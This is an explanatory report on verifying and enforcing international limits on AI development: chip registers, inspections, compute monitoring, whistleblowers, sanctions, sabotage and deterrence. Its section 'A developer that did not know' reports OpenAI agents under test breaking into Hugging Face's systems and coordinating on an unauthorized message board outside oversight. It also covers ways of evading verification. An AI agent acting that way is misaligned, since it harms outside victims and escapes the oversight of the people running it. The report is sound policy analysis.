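Once a site is on the register, inspectors can visit and check a random sample of the listed serial numbers against the chips in the racks, noting any missing or extra chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such inspections as "currently deployable" and calls them the most straightforward method of verification. However, they take a lot of labour, and a visit shows only what was there on the day. The same survey cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, which would include continuous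 monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible.

A criminal case shows why inspectors have to do more than read labels. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with convincing stickers replaced servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of everyone they meet and test that the equipment works. These men were allegedly deceiving an export agency, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes much more formidable opponents, governments that might spend billions of dollars on defeating the inspectors.

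Inspectors can use cameras to monitor sites between visits. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 cameras, along with 400 radiation and other sensors and over 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. In the 1990s, UN inspectors used remote-controlled cameras to monitor Iraq's missile engine test stands. Inspectors must now also guard against AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking the staff on camera to do something unexpected, and combining the video with data from other sensors so that a cheat would have to falsify all of it at once.

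The MIRI agreement would keep inspectors at data centres full-time, at least at first. Military and intelligence data centres would have more monitoring instruments and fewer foreign inspectors. The drafters accept that other states may consider this unfair.

All of this depends on the host country continuing to admit inspectors. Under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side inspected the other's bases. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could properly check whether the other did. When a country refuses inspections, everyone at least knows that something has changed. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a sign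 of a violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do.

### Checking what the chips are computing

A visitor to a data centre cannot see whether the machines are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made an influential early proposal for finding out. The title refers to a language model from the company DeepMind. The method has three parts:

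1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the internal numbers of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to prove how it arrived at those numbers.
3. Monitors follow the supply of chips, so that nobody can assemble a large stock that does not save snapshots.

An inspector can then retrieve some snapshots and ask the developer to account for them. If the developer's records would not produce those snapshots, either the records are false or the chip was used for something else. Shavit wanted developers to be able to account for the snapshots without handing over their models or data, and excluded consumer devices from the system.

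The inspector does not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses a share *p* of the chips and the inspector picks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing the run is about:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If, for example, a forbidden run uses 1 percent of the chips and an inspector examines snapshots from 300 chips, the inspector has about a 5 percent chance of missing the run. This hypothetical calculation assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that a snapshot from a forbidden run is always recognizable.

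Shavit's proposal relies on the chip to record its own activity, which is a problem if inspectors distrust the manufacturer or suspect the owner of tampering with the chip. Baker and colleagues therefore add devices outside the chip. Some would copy the data that passes between chips. Others would measure physical quantities such as power use, from which inspectors could estimate how much work the chips had done. A separate computer trusted by both sides would rerun samples of the work the owner had declared. If the declared work accounted for only 80 percent of the estimated total, the owner would have to explain the remaining 20 percent.

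Engineers have begun to test some methods of detection. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 GPU. The recordings cover training, running finished models and work unrelated to AI, and some include training hidden in what was supposed to be ordinary service to users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world at the connection it must all pass through. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how people used the chips, but they would need other methods to determine whether that use was legal.

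These methods are not yet a finished inspection system. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the chip-based and device-based checks until much more research is done. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was made more than a year earlier.

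In the meantime, the drafters propose cruder measures. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This would be effective, but it would also stop all legal work on those chips, which gives owners and their governments a good reason to pay for better monitoring.

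Restrictions on research need a different kind of check, because a new training method may begin as a few lines of code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that organizations likely to do restricted work should declare themselves and let an AI system screen their code, experiment logs and documents. The system would report possible violations to inspectors and show them nothing else. Inspectors would need to know that the system had examined the right code and that nobody had manipulated it. The paper also proposes full-time auditors inside some of these organizations, and compares them to the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants.

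### A developer that did not know

These checks compare what a developer has declared with what its chips have done, but a developer can declare only what it knows about. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of these agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

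OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents nine days after it started and four days after the victim went public, even though the activity was large. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Looking for a secret project is a different task. OpenAI was not hiding a laboratory, and the intrusion had a victim who noticed it and said so, whereas a forbidden training run might harm nobody until it was over. But the incident does show that inspectors can't fully rely on a developer's own account of its systems, because an honest declaration may be wrong. This is only one case, and most training runs involve nothing like it. Still, in nine days the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could complete three training runs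 at the MIRI ceiling.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People can reveal what instruments miss, and governments already know how to question them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence the parts of verification that need the least preparation. They are much less sure how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

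The number of AI researchers to monitor is manageable. The MIRI agreement estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the technical body would track where people with relevant experience work. A precedent dates from 1994, when an international centre began finding peaceful jobs for Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

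Whistleblowers would be protected from dismissal and prosecution and, if necessary, given asylum abroad with their families. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them. They might also be offered money, although this may look like paying citizens to betray their country.

A large secret project is risky for its organizers because any participant could report it. If each of 100 participants independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In a real project the participants would not decide independently. The organizers would choose loyal people, tell each of them as little as possible, and threaten them all with the same punishment.

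Intelligence agencies would supply much of the remaining information. The MIRI agreement does not give the technical body its own spy service, which the drafters say would be unprecedented. Instead, states would pass on what they found. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body knew. This arrangement is probably realistic, but it leaves the body dependent on what rival governments decide to tell it. If one of them exaggerated or withheld information, the body might have no independent way of knowing.

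Private groups sometimes discover secret programs before inspectors do. Wasil and colleagues describe how an Iranian opposition movement exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

### Two weapons programmes that escaped notice

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities. During the 1980s, Iraq also worked on a nuclear bomb at undeclared sites. Inspectors discovered this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Using a defector's information, they found uranium enrichment equipment that June, and in July Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme.

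Foreign intelligence had also missed most of Iraq's nuclear program. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study for the US Air Force, the American target list included two nuclear sites at the start of the war. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure partly to its habit of inspecting individual facilities. The agency has since tried to assess each country's nuclear capabilities as a whole, using whatever information it can get. A chip inspectorate that only checked the register would repeat the IAEA's earlier mistake.

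The Soviet Union hid a much larger effort. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and took effect in 1975, while expanding a secret biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian research, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments were suspicious, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992, and that year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme.

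Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's reliance on self-reporting by states, since it had no inspectors. The case also counts against relying too heavily on whistleblowers. The calculation above implies that a programme involving so many people would be exposed almost at once, but this one ran for well over a decade before a senior insider revealed it.

Both governments broke treaties they had joined, and in both cases a defector supplied decisive information. An AI project on the scale of Colossus would be harder to hide than either program because it would need 300 MW of power, which a biological laboratory does not. A small team working on more efficient training methods would leave much less evidence, and in that respect it is closer to the Soviet case.

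### Why most alarms would be false

Violations are likely to be rare, which causes trouble even for a good detector. Take an invented example of 10,000 sites, five of which are breaking the rules. A monitoring system raises an alarm at 90 percent of the guilty sites and at only 1 percent of the innocent ones. On average, it produces 4.5 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

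4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 99.95) = 4.3 percent

More than 95 percent of alarms would be false. The figure of 10,000 sites is plausible, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

Following each alarm with a different kind of check would reduce the number of false alarms. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, about four correct alarms and one false one remain, so 80 percent are real. However, the two checks together miss nearly one in five violators on average, whereas the first alone misses one in ten. Satellite images and electricity records may not be independent enough, because both may mistake the same paper mill for a data centre. An inspector who goes inside will not make that mistake.

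The MIRI agreement allows at most 20 such surprise visits a year in any one country. If all the alarms in the example came from a single country, following them up would take five years unless a second test ruled some out. The governing council must also approve each visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection on its own territory, and the other would then have to decide how to respond based on its own intelligence.

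## How an unauthorized project would be stopped

If inspectors find a hidden data centre and are fairly sure its owner is training a forbidden model, someone has to stop the training and then keep the model's files, the chips and the methods from being used elsewhere. The published proposals differ on who should do this.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a watchdog in 2018 that would use its own agents to stop an unauthorized project, but they did not explain how the agents would enter a site if refused access.

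MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a council and a technical body establish the facts of a violation, and that member states then end it by imposing sanctions, planting malware or sending aircraft. Members could also take these measures against non-members. The paper estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

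*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an arrangement with no central body. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that looks likely to give one country decisive power over the rest, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The available measures are much the same whoever acts, and the table lists them from mildest to most severe. The deadlines for explanations and inspections come from the MIRI agreement, and the other times are rough estimates.

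| Response | Who acts | Legal authority | Speed | What it leaves uncontained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Another member state | The treaty | 5 days | Everything, and the developer now has a warning |
| Special inspection | Inspectors whom the host admits | The treaty | 24 hours after the council's order | Files and staff that left before the visit |
| Suspension of chips and cloud access | Exporting states and cloud companies | National export law | Hours for a cloud account, years for chips | Chips the project already has |
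| Sanctions | States, alone or through the UN Security Council | National law, or Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Weeks to impose, years to work | The project itself |
| Seizure or shutdown | The host state's police | The host state's own law | Hours, if the host is willing | Copies elsewhere and what the staff know |
| Cyber sabotage | Intelligence agencies | Disputed | Months or years to prepare | Backups and undamaged chips |
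| Armed force | National armed forces | Chapter VII, or a disputed claim of self-defence | Hours or days, if forces are ready | Copies, surviving staff and a hostile government |

### Questions and inspections

Any member of the MIRI agreement can question another's conduct. The accused state must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it fully within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council orders an inspection, officials from another member may watch the site and search anyone who leaves until the inspectors enter.

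A search at the gate would catch a lorry full of chips, but it would not catch a copy of the model. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits per second, the developer could send it abroad in:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The host may also refuse an inspection, as North Korea did. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon, because its measurements and foreign intelligence suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea turned the inspectors away, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members may do on three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze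 its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it left the treaty with one day's notice, claiming it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

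The demand for an inspection drew attention to the false declaration but did not get inspectors into the two sites. The 1994 deal achieved more by stopping plutonium production for about eight years. People still argue over whether the United States should have kept the deal despite the uranium programme, and the treaty's members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

The MIRI drafters' earlier text, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes leaving much harder. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other states may still attack any superintelligence project it starts. A government planning such a project would have little reason to surrender its chips first, but its refusal would at least reveal its intentions early.

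### Suspending chips and cloud access

Exporting countries can withhold chips without entering the violator's territory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty based on this approach, called the Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether countries met them. If a country failed the check, members of the agreement would not sell it large quantities of the most advanced AI chips until it complied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards.

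Each exporter would act under its own law, so the agreement would not need a vote at the United Nations. It would also need few members, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes exempting ordinary electronics and controlling only about one chip in every 400,000.

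The agreement would grow out of existing American export controls in four stages:

1. Exporters set up a register of advanced chips, which could start with reports from just six companies.
2. They record who is responsible for each chip at every stage, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing one, and they carry out random audits.
3. They require security features in the chips, which might include location checks and a way to disable a chip remotely.
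4. They withhold chips from countries outside the agency's system.

Belfield expects countries with strict rules to support the agreement, because they would not want to supply a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven. He also warns that the agreement would encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and training methods that need less compute. Countries without access might resent the division into haves and have-nots, as many do in the nuclear case. China might see the agreement as hostile, although it would give China a way to regain access to chips it cannot buy now.

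A more basic difficulty is that a suspension does not affect chips already delivered. Belfield replies that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since new generations make them uncompetitive within months or years. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep a country from leading the field, but it is much weaker if the aim is to enforce a fixed ceiling. Chips that can train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP today will still be able to do so in ten years. The MIRI agreement would even prohibit research into better chips, so the old ones would go out of date more slowly, and a violator would lose them mainly through breakdowns. If 0.45 percent of chips fail each year, the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the share still working after ten years is:

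(1 − 0.0045)¹⁰ = 0.956, or about 96 percent

Older chips would presumably fail more often than this, but not often enough to stop a project that needs only a few weeks. The MIRI agreement addresses the objection that existing chips make cheating too quick. If states dismantled the chips and the factories beforehand, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The agreement keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and it relies on inspectors and other governments to act in time.

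A developer that rents its chips is easier to stop, because the cloud company can close the account within hours of a government order. Someone has to notice the work first, so Belfield would extend the reporting of large cloud jobs for foreign customers. Closing the account doesn't stop the customer from using a model it has already downloaded.

Exporting countries also have to keep the controls in place when they would rather sell. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a licensing system for AI chips with three tiers of countries, which the Trump administration abandoned, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to China if they gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown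 University, warns that such deals weaken American leverage.

That December the United States formed a supply pact called Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to AFP's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025), the pact is meant to secure supplies and avoid dependence on China. Cooperating for this reason does not commit a country to refusing a profitable sale on safety grounds.

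### Sanctions and the veto

Any government can restrict its own trade with a violator. Only the Security Council can require all UN members to do the same, by acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first find a threat to international peace, and can then order sanctions under Article 41 or authorize force under Article 42. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. The Council therefore cannot use these powers against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build AGI.

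The UN Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test and tightened them several times, but North Korea tested five more bombs by 2017. The sanctions made the programme more expensive without ending it. People who still favour sanctions blame poor enforcement, particularly by China and Russia. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored violations.

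Syria's chemical weapons are a more encouraging case, at least at the start. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States, which blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, negotiated an alternative with the Americans. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 an international mission had removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Removing them took inspectors, a threat of force and an ally who wanted the strikes called off, and no single measure on the ladder would have been enough.

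But Syria had not declared everything. International investigators blamed the government for further attacks, including one with sarin that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria and Russia rejected this finding. The Council had promised Chapter VII measures in the 2013 resolution if Syria cheated, but imposing them required another vote. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and that autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018, both times without the Council's authorization.

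A country that ran a forbidden AGI project could expect similar treatment if a permanent member protected it. The Council would probably be most useful against a government with no powerful allies.

### Seizure by the host government

If the host government wants to stop the project, most of these difficulties disappear. Police can raid the building under national law and cut its power within hours, and foreign specialists can lawfully help at the host's invitation. The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a government that discovers a training run above the limits to halt and report it. A state would usually respond this way to a company or small group that it wasn't protecting.

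A raid that secures the chips may not stop the model from spreading. The terabyte model in the earlier example would fit in the memory of sixteen H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The MIRI agreement lets anyone keep that many chips without declaring them. Someone who obtained a copy could therefore run it on legal equipment, though probably not for many users at once.

The staff of an unauthorized project would also remember their work after it was stopped. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the uranium enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Raiding the Dutch plant after he left would not have helped.

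The MIRI agreement would have each state punish forbidden research severely enough to deter it. The proposal suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. It also mentions a gentler precedent from after the Second World War, when the United States gave German rocket engineers well-paid work, which kept their skills under its control. A researcher who is paid well and not prosecuted may be less likely to resume the work in another country.

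### Cyber sabotage

A government that cannot send police to stop a project may use malware to sabotage it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, although neither has officially admitted it. Stuxnet infected the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010.

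Analysts estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, where other people could study it. Lawyers generally regard physical damage of this kind as a use of force, but they disagree about whether Stuxnet amounted to an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself by force.

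A saboteur might corrupt an AI project's training data or introduce errors that make the model worse. But developers save their progress regularly, so once they discover the problem, they can go back to a clean copy and lose only the work done since then. To cause a long delay, the saboteur would have to remain undetected for weeks, as Stuxnet did, or physically damage the chips, and even then copies stored elsewhere would survive.

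### Armed force and self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorizes it. A government may also invite foreign troops onto its own territory. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. They often cite a test that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out in the 1840s, after British forces had destroyed the American steamer *Caroline*. Under this test, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no other choice and no time to deliberate.

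Preventive self-defence, which means attacking to stop a danger that may develop later, has much less support. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel said Iraq would have used it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

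The bombs destroyed the reactor. Israel's defenders credit the raid with keeping a nuclear bomb from Saddam Hussein. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that the attack led Saddam to begin the secret programme that inspectors discovered in 1991. If she is right, the raid led Iraq to replace a site inspectors could visit with several they did not know about.

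Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Late that year, the IAEA still could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A copied model would be even harder to trace, since it has no mass and gives off no radiation.

The MIRI agreement nevertheless permits force. Its "Protective Actions" include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, and a state may take them when there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The state must normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The state must also publish the targets and the conditions for ending the attack. The council reviews the action only afterwards, so a single member could bomb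 a data centre before having to defend its evidence.

This would be a serious weakness if the evidence were wrong, and most alarms are likely to be false. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed, as inspectors later established.

The agreement bases these powers on self-defence and says that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. This is hard to justify under the usual reading of Article 51. Training a model is not an armed attack, and nobody could show that the finished model was about to launch one. It could be argued in reply that a state which waits for a superintelligence to attack will be unable to defend itself afterwards. This seems a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that the law already allows a pre-emptive strike.

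Members would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. Between members, this promise might count as consent. However, lawyers dispute whether a state can consent years in advance to an attack it later opposes, and the Charter takes priority over other treaties. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it, unless that country agrees.

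### Deterrence without a central body

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that governments would use sabotage whether or not a treaty authorized it. Under MAIM, states watch one another's AI projects. If a rival seems to be heading for a monopoly on superintelligence, they can covertly degrade its training runs, then openly attack its systems, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Because each government expects this response, none tries to gain a monopoly. To keep the arrangement stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

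MAIM's name recalls mutually assured destruction, in which a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on what it believes about unfinished software. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that MAIM depends on nations observing each other's progress and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. A state may miss a dangerous project if it sees too little, or attack a harmless one if it reads too much into what it sees. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical of the proposal.

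*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, arguing that it might gain time, but doubts that it could stop AI permanently. Sabotage can cripple a large data centre, but algorithms and chips keep improving in many places, and these improvements may eventually let a developer do without one.

The paper also warns that the milder forms of sabotage may stop working. Even in wartime, the countries with the best hackers have carried out few cyberattacks that did severe, well-aimed damage. A government-protected AI project could also use its own AI systems to find and repair security flaws. If sabotage failed, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and one side might attack a data centre because it wrongly believed a decisive training run was under way there.

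Deterrence also works only if all the important parties already believe in it. A government that sees AGI as an ordinary commercial product may not realize that its rivals regard a certain training run as grounds for war. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the kinds of training runs regarded this way would keep changing as the technology improved, which makes misunderstandings more likely than with nuclear weapons.

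In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics of MAIM. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state seeking total dominance starts the coercion, and that a rival who threatens to stop it is defending the balance of power. They concede that governments do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change, since mutually assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too.

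The reply works best when a state is obviously seeking dominance. Often this will not be obvious, because a country that wants AGI for medicine may build much the same data centre as one that wants it for conquest. Norms may well adapt, but possibly too slowly. The Cuban missile crisis came 13 years after the Soviet Union's first nuclear test, and a race to superintelligence might not last that long.

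### Threatening a nuclear power

The most serious objection to all these plans is that attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might start a nuclear war.

Yudkowsky has defended the threat of force since 2023, when his *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He addresses the risk of nuclear retaliation at greater length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a post from April 2026, using the example of North Korea, which he credits with around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the United States and China should warn it that they are frightened and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He rejects any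 first use of nuclear weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with its own, because it would not survive the consequences, and he does not think the small chance that it might should wreck an agreement that protects everyone.

His broader argument is that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People can avoid prison for tax evasion by paying their taxes, and a government could avoid an air strike by not building the data centre. He therefore wants the threat stated plainly and long in advance. He cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness, and suggests that Saddam made a similar mistake over Kuwait in 1990. The post does not discuss MAIM, but the argument also counts against it, because governments under MAIM have to guess what their rivals will tolerate, whereas a treaty can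 set a numerical limit.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement is about. Let *p* be the chance that the project would cause human extinction if nobody stopped it, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this, and *q* the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. If, to keep things simple, the war would be as bad as extinction, a strike reduces the expected harm only when:

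*q* < *s* × *p*

Suppose *p* is 10 percent, the figure the MIRI drafters use for the risk from AI in general, and *s*, the chance that a strike works, is 50 percent. The strike is then worth the risk only if the chance of nuclear war is below 5 percent. If *p* is 1 percent, the limit falls to 0.5 percent. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the true limits are somewhat higher, and much higher for a country with few weapons. But if the developer has copies elsewhere, *s* falls sharply, which lowers the limits. No government could estimate any of these chances with much confidence.

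Yudkowsky would put *p* far higher than 10 percent for a real superintelligence. But a strike would be a response to one particular violation, and a single training run just above the ceiling is very unlikely to end the world. His best reply is that one unpunished violation would encourage others until the agreement collapsed, so a strike would be valuable mostly because it preserved the rule. That is plausible, but a government that acted on it would risk a nuclear war over a data centre that may itself be harmless.

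Past attacks are limited evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to a strike on its AGI project. Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. Recent conventional attacks on nuclear powers did not lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India fired missiles at air bases in Pakistan, and the fighting ended within days. The next month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. These two cases support Yudkowsky's view that a nuclear power will not necessarily respond to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. But neither attacker was trying to take away a technology that the other side might consider essential to its survival.

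North Korea is also an easy example because the United States and China, the world's two strongest countries, are on the same side. A secret project in either country would set them against each other. The MIRI agreement acknowledges that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own safety. In that case, the council could not control what followed, and the two governments would return to deterring each other, much as MAIM describes.

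## What a cooperative organization would do

A cooperative organization tries to keep disputes from escalating by giving governments reasons to follow the rules willingly. The published designs take two main forms. Some leave development to separate companies and laboratories and create an international body to set rules for all of them. Others have the member states build AGI in a joint project.

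Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list eight tasks for international bodies: safety research, building agreement about AI's risks and opportunities, developing advanced AI, widening access to it, setting safety standards, helping governments apply the standards, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. (Lewis Ho, the lead author, is not the Anson Ho who studied algorithmic progress.) They divide these tasks among four possible institutions:

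- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence about risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computers and models they need, much as CERN gives physicists a shared particle accelerator.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly. Gavi does something similar with vaccines.
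- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and help governments apply them. It might also monitor compliance and control inputs.

Monitoring and input control come closest to enforcement, and Ho and colleagues are less sure about them than about standards. They expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

### Rules for separate developers

An organization can bind developers tightly or loosely. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020), which proposes an intergovernmental organization to set AI standards, distinguishes hard law from soft law. Hard law imposes precise, binding obligations that a third party can interpret and enforce. Soft law, such as a voluntary code of conduct, lacks at least one of these features.

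Christoph (2024) wrote *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The paper offers a full design close to the hard end of the range. IAIGO would be a UN treaty organization with an assembly of states, companies and civil society groups, a council to run it and enforce its rules, a board of scientists, and a commission on ethics and equity.

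In the assembly, countries with advanced AI would have 100 basic votes each, those in a middle tier 50, and the rest 25. The top two tiers would receive extra votes for technology or population, but Christoph gives no formula for these. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority, yet no coalition could exercise more than 40 percent of the votes. If "coalition" means any group that votes together, no major decision could pass. Christoph presumably means formal blocs, but he does not define them.

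IAIGO would license high-performance computing facilities and monitor any that exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. Developers would report training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, or 86,400 seconds, so the threshold is:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.6 × 10²² FLOP

These thresholds are far too low to separate AGI from narrower systems, which is how Christoph presents them. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took more than three times as much compute, and nobody considers it an AGI. The thresholds make more sense as a trigger for inspection.

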